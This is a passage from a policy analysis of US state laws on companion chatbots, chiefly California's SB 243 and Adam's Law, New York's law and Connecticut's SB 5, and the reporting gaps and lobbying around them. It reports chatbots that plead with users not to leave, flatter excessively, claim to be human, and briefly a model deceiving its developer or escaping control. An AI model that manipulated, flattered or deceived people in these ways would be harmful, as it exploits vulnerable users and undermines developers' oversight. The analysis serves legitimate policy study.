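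A duty to disclose that an account is a bot would be a reasonable compromise, since it suppresses no argument. The labelling experiments described earlier suggest that disclosure would do little to reduce an argument's persuasiveness. But it would matter for testimony, because readers could hardly believe a labelled chatbot that claimed to have been assaulted. Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to include disclosure, transparency about what companies train models to do, and limits on political outreach. The limits on outreach would be the hardest to reconcile with free expression. Platforms would still have to find the accounts of people who ignore these rules.

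The experiment is *Incident 1043* in the AI Incident Database. Software classified it under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which fits fairly well even though the researchers wanted knowledge rather than money. Under research ethics and Reddit's rules, they should have prevented the deception, but no law clearly required them to prevent or report it. The consequences were a formal warning, banned accounts and an abandoned paper, with apparently no legal penalty.

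## Laws written for companion chatbots

Most of the laws in the cases so far are about other subjects, such as defective products, misleading advertising or medical devices. Since 2025, American states have also passed laws about companion chatbots, starting with New York and California. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists Washington, Oregon, Nebraska, Idaho, Iowa, Georgia and Connecticut among the states that followed. Most of these laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Some of the newer ones also restrict manipulation, but mainly of children.

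### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition depends on what the chatbot can do, while medical device law starts from what the maker intends, so a company has less to gain from careful advertising under the California law.

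The law excludes three kinds of product:

- bots that people use only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help
- video game characters that can talk only about the game
- voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses

Anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to Californians (an "operator") must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually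 explicit material.

SB 243's protections for minors apply only to users the company knows are minors. The law did not require companies to ask users their age, and a company that never asks will know of few minors.

SB 243 lets anyone injured by an operator's violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. This is useful when a notice is missing but may not help much after a death. The main duty is to maintain a protocol, so an operator whose protocol failed one night could argue that it had complied. SB 243 also has no rule covering a character that asks a boy to be faithful to it, as Sewell Setzer's allegedly did. His mother would still have had to rely on product liability and negligence law, which SB 243 leaves in place.

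### What the annual reports will show

From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report will describe the operator's protocols and include the number of times the operator referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year.

The number of referrals could easily mislead people. Suppose 1,000 users of each of two apps mention suicide in a year, and each user whom the app detects gets one referral. If the first app detects 900 of these users and the second detects 200, they will report 900 and 200 referrals. A parent comparing the published figures might well choose the second app, even though it missed 800 users.

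The count also doesn't show how many people received the referrals or what the chatbot wrote afterwards. It leaves out deaths and hospital admissions, and an operator cannot add these because the law limits the report to the listed items. The translator in Ghent, who stopped working and eating but never mentioned suicide, would not appear in the figures.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to undergo regular outside audits and to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. Trade groups including TechNet opposed that version, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the audits and both reporting requirements. It still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but not to report the results.

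### New York and Connecticut

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Like SB 243, it requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, according to the text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* on Public.Law. It also requires a notice at the start of each session and every three hours telling users that they are talking to an AI, as Rockland County Business Journal reports. The notices are for adults as well as children, but they probably wouldn't have helped the translator any more than his app's label did.

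Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), signed in May 2026 as SB 5, deals with manipulation much more directly. Its companion rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human. If they know or have reason to believe that a user is under 18, they also need measures against listed manipulative techniques. These include excessive praise, encouraging children to keep things from their parents, asking for gifts to maintain the relationship, and simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a child tries to end a conversation.

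De Freitas and colleagues found pleading of that kind in several popular apps, so the ban addresses a documented practice, and its terms are specific enough to test. But it covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction". If a model learned to plead in training, the company could argue that nobody intended it. A further clause forbids optimising engagement in ways that disregard the list, which may apply to a company that trained its model to keep people talking. The required measures also need only "meet or exceed industry standards", which may be low given how common such goodbyes are.

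Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce these rules. Adults get the disclosures and crisis referrals, but the rules still allow a companion chatbot to send them messages begging them not to go to bed.

### Testing the definitions

The three states' definitions look similar but give different results for a companion app, a general assistant used as a confidant, and a video game character.

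| Product | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered if it has all three features that the law lists | Covered |
| General assistant used as a confidant | Probably covered | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Character in a video game | Exempt if it can talk only about the game | No specific exemption, so the three features decide | Exempt if it can talk only about the game |

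New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A typical companion app meets all of these conditions.

Suppose a man uses a general-purpose assistant for spreadsheets at work and tells it about his divorce every night. Under California's SB 243, the assistant is probably a companion chatbot, since it can meet his social needs and he doesn't use it only for productivity. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether SB 243 covers it, unless an exclusion applies, and CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as a chatbot covered by the law. In New York, the assistant may fall outside the definition if it never asks about his feelings unprompted.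 New York also excludes systems whose makers primarily design and market them for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition "slightly broader", and that difference could determine whether the man's assistant is covered.

DLA Piper (2026) says Connecticut's definition appears to cover every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers. The firm warns that the law may amount to a ban on providing chatbots to minors, because guardrails on language models are hard to build. That warning seems too strong, because the law requires operators to have measures that meet industry standards but does not make them liable every time a measure fails.

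California and Connecticut exempt game characters from their companion chatbot laws if the characters cannot discuss mental health or hold a conversation about anything outside the game. A blacksmith in a fantasy game who can discuss only swords is exempt. He may lose the exemption if a language model writes his lines and a player can get him to talk about her insomnia. A studio therefore has to know what players can get its characters to discuss, which is difficult to establish by testing. The rule still makes sense, because lonely players can become attached to game characters too.

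Broad definitions of companion chatbots burden ordinary businesses. Before Newsom signed SB 243, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned companies that the bill might cover their virtual assistants and website chatbots. For a shop, a crisis protocol is a small burden compared with the risk of being sued for lacking one.

### Adam's Law

When Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or of other specified behaviour. Newsom feared the bill would effectively ban companion chatbots for minors. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, said the bill threatened learning tools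 and crisis interventions. The worry about a ban was reasonable, because almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough.

The following year's bill, SB 1119, instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent such replies. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the bill.

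The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but goes much further for users under 18. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators that admit children must assess the risk of "covered harms" from its use, including severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm. No malfunction is necessary. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

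- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- expressing romantic interest in a child
- discouraging breaks
- claiming to have emotions
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"

The flattery rule addresses the bookkeeper's problem but doesn't cover her, because she is 54. If she had been 16 and planning to leave school for pottery, a court could have asked whether six weeks of praise was proportionate to the plan's merits. The standard is vague, but it at least directs courts to the right question.

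Adam's Law also bars a chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. For children, this largely closes the loophole that lets a general assistant act as a therapist as long as its maker doesn't call it one.

A child may use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent relaxes these limits. The daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's. Still, the limits should mostly affect the heavy users researchers worry about most.

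If a child makes a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, operators must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line, though press coverage has described this as a duty to alert parents. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations", it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. That would preserve the kind of evidence now at issue in the Character.AI bankruptcy. But the operator doesn't have to tell the state, and the operator itself may rarely learn of a death if all it sees is that the conversations have stopped.

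By 2028, the attorney general must set up a way for consumers to submit complaints. Operators must also undergo independent audits from 2029, but those with annual revenue below $500 million, which would include a company the size of Character Technologies, are exempt until 2032.

A prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for damages. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, which could exclude a child who has only become dependent on a chatbot.

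The timetable also appears to leave a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the next year, but the new protections start on 1 July 2027. For the six months in between, California law might not require even the three-hour reminder to take a break.

### Lobbying over exemptions

Companies have tried to influence these definitions. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured the industry. Five exempted chatbots within another service, which could have excluded chatbots from Meta and Google. The bills also limited who could sue, in the strictest cases to the attorney general, and narrowed when the rules for children applied. Hawaii's bill, for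 example, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said technology lobbyists often supply the full text of bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been consistent about what it wanted. The similar wording suggests coordination but does not establish who wrote the exemptions.

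An exemption for chatbots built into other apps is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a teenager can become just as attached to a companion inside a messaging app as to one in a standalone app. The exemption might spare a bank's help bot from pointless warnings, but an exclusion for customer service already does that.

### Why a death is not a "critical safety incident"

California and New York also have laws on the most powerful AI models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, and a model's deception of its developer. Connecticut's SB 5 uses a very similar list to decide which employees of AI developers get special whistleblower protections, and its wording shows why a death like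 Adam Raine's would not normally qualify.

Under SB 5, a catastrophic risk involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight. If sixty people died by suicide within one year after talking to the same chatbot, the number of deaths would exceed the threshold, but they would probably not count as a single incident of this kind.

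One death can be enough if the developer lost control of the model. But a company that can change or withdraw its chatbot at any time, as OpenAI showed it could when it withdrew its sycophantic update, has not obviously lost control of it. Deception counts only if the model deceives the developer, so a character that tells a fourteen-year-old user it is real doesn't qualify.

These laws leave out individual deaths because they are meant for catastrophes. A company could therefore have staff and procedures for reporting incidents, and a state office ready to receive the reports, but no duty to report a user's death. The EU's code of practice avoids this gap because its reporting rules also cover serious harm to one person.

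### A general duty of care

A list of banned techniques covers only the techniques legislators have thought of. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes that Congress impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers, requiring them to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for those harms and publish the results. The advocacy group says that no federal law specifically requires such tests, and that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises.

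Such a duty would suit harm that occurs without a malfunction, because the central question would be what a careful company should have expected. If an app kept children awake in a new way, a prosecutor could act before the legislature added that method to a list. A court has already accepted a similar duty under Florida law for the purposes of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, but a federal statute would establish the duty in every state. The statute would not protect adults, and a family would presumably still have to show that the breach led to the injury.

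The best objection is that companies would not know in advance how much care was enough. A company afraid of being sued might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with teenagers, including some who might have nobody else to talk to. Published safety tests would help define the standard over time, as professional practice does in medicine, but the first few companies sued would have had to guess what it required.

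### Patchworks, age checks and moral panic

Ambrose (2026) argues more broadly against much of this legislation in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and shootings show a clear need for effective rules, but argues that legislators in a moral panic are copying ineffective measures from social media.

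Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warns of a patchwork that would complicate compliance without protecting children. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) also found that definitions varied widely among bills in 34 states. The patchwork criticism is fair for definitions, as the example of the general assistant shows, but weaker for duties, because most bills never become law and a company can meet several states' disclosure and crisis rules with one careful protocol.

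Ambrose objects to making every user prove their age and prefers a "child flag" that parents can set once on a device. California has moved in a similar direction with Adam's Law, under which operators rely mainly on an age signal from the operating system or app store, or else give all users the children's protections. Companies therefore don't have to collect every user's identity documents, but a child using an adult's phone may still be treated as an adult.

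Ambrose also tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", promote an "addiction" narrative or rely on warning labels. The experiments described earlier support the point about labels, and the evidence on addiction is unsettled. The objection to regulating sycophancy is weaker, because there is experimental evidence that sycophancy affects people's judgment, even if "excessive praise" is hard to define.

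### Federal and European proposals

Ambrose has some praise for the CHATBOT Act, which senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. It would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Parental controls help less when parents don't know how attached their child is to a chatbot, as in Sewell Setzer's case.

A federal law could also override the states' laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on free speech grounds, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. Nelson Mullins notes that an executive order does not have the same power to pre-empt state law as an act of Congress. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the administration has since asked Congress not to pre-empt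 state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots. States therefore have a political reason, as well as a protective one, to write laws that protect children but not adults. The free speech challenge could still matter, because a rule against flattery regulates what a chatbot says more directly than an age check does.

The proposed EU KIDS Act would avoid some of the American arguments over definitions, because its rule on emotional dependence covers general chatbots as well as companion chatbots. The rule also depends on the likely effect on a child rather than on the company's intention.

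No one has yet been able to enforce the American rules that come closest to addressing manipulation, because Connecticut's take effect in January 2027 and most of California's in July 2027.

California will record crisis referrals, but neither California nor Connecticut requires operators to report a user's injury or death to the state. Their newest laws treat the manipulation of children as its own category and require companies to act against it, but give adults little more than disclosure and a crisis line. In California, a child harmed by a violation of Adam's Law will be able to sue, while in Connecticut only the attorney general can enforce the law.
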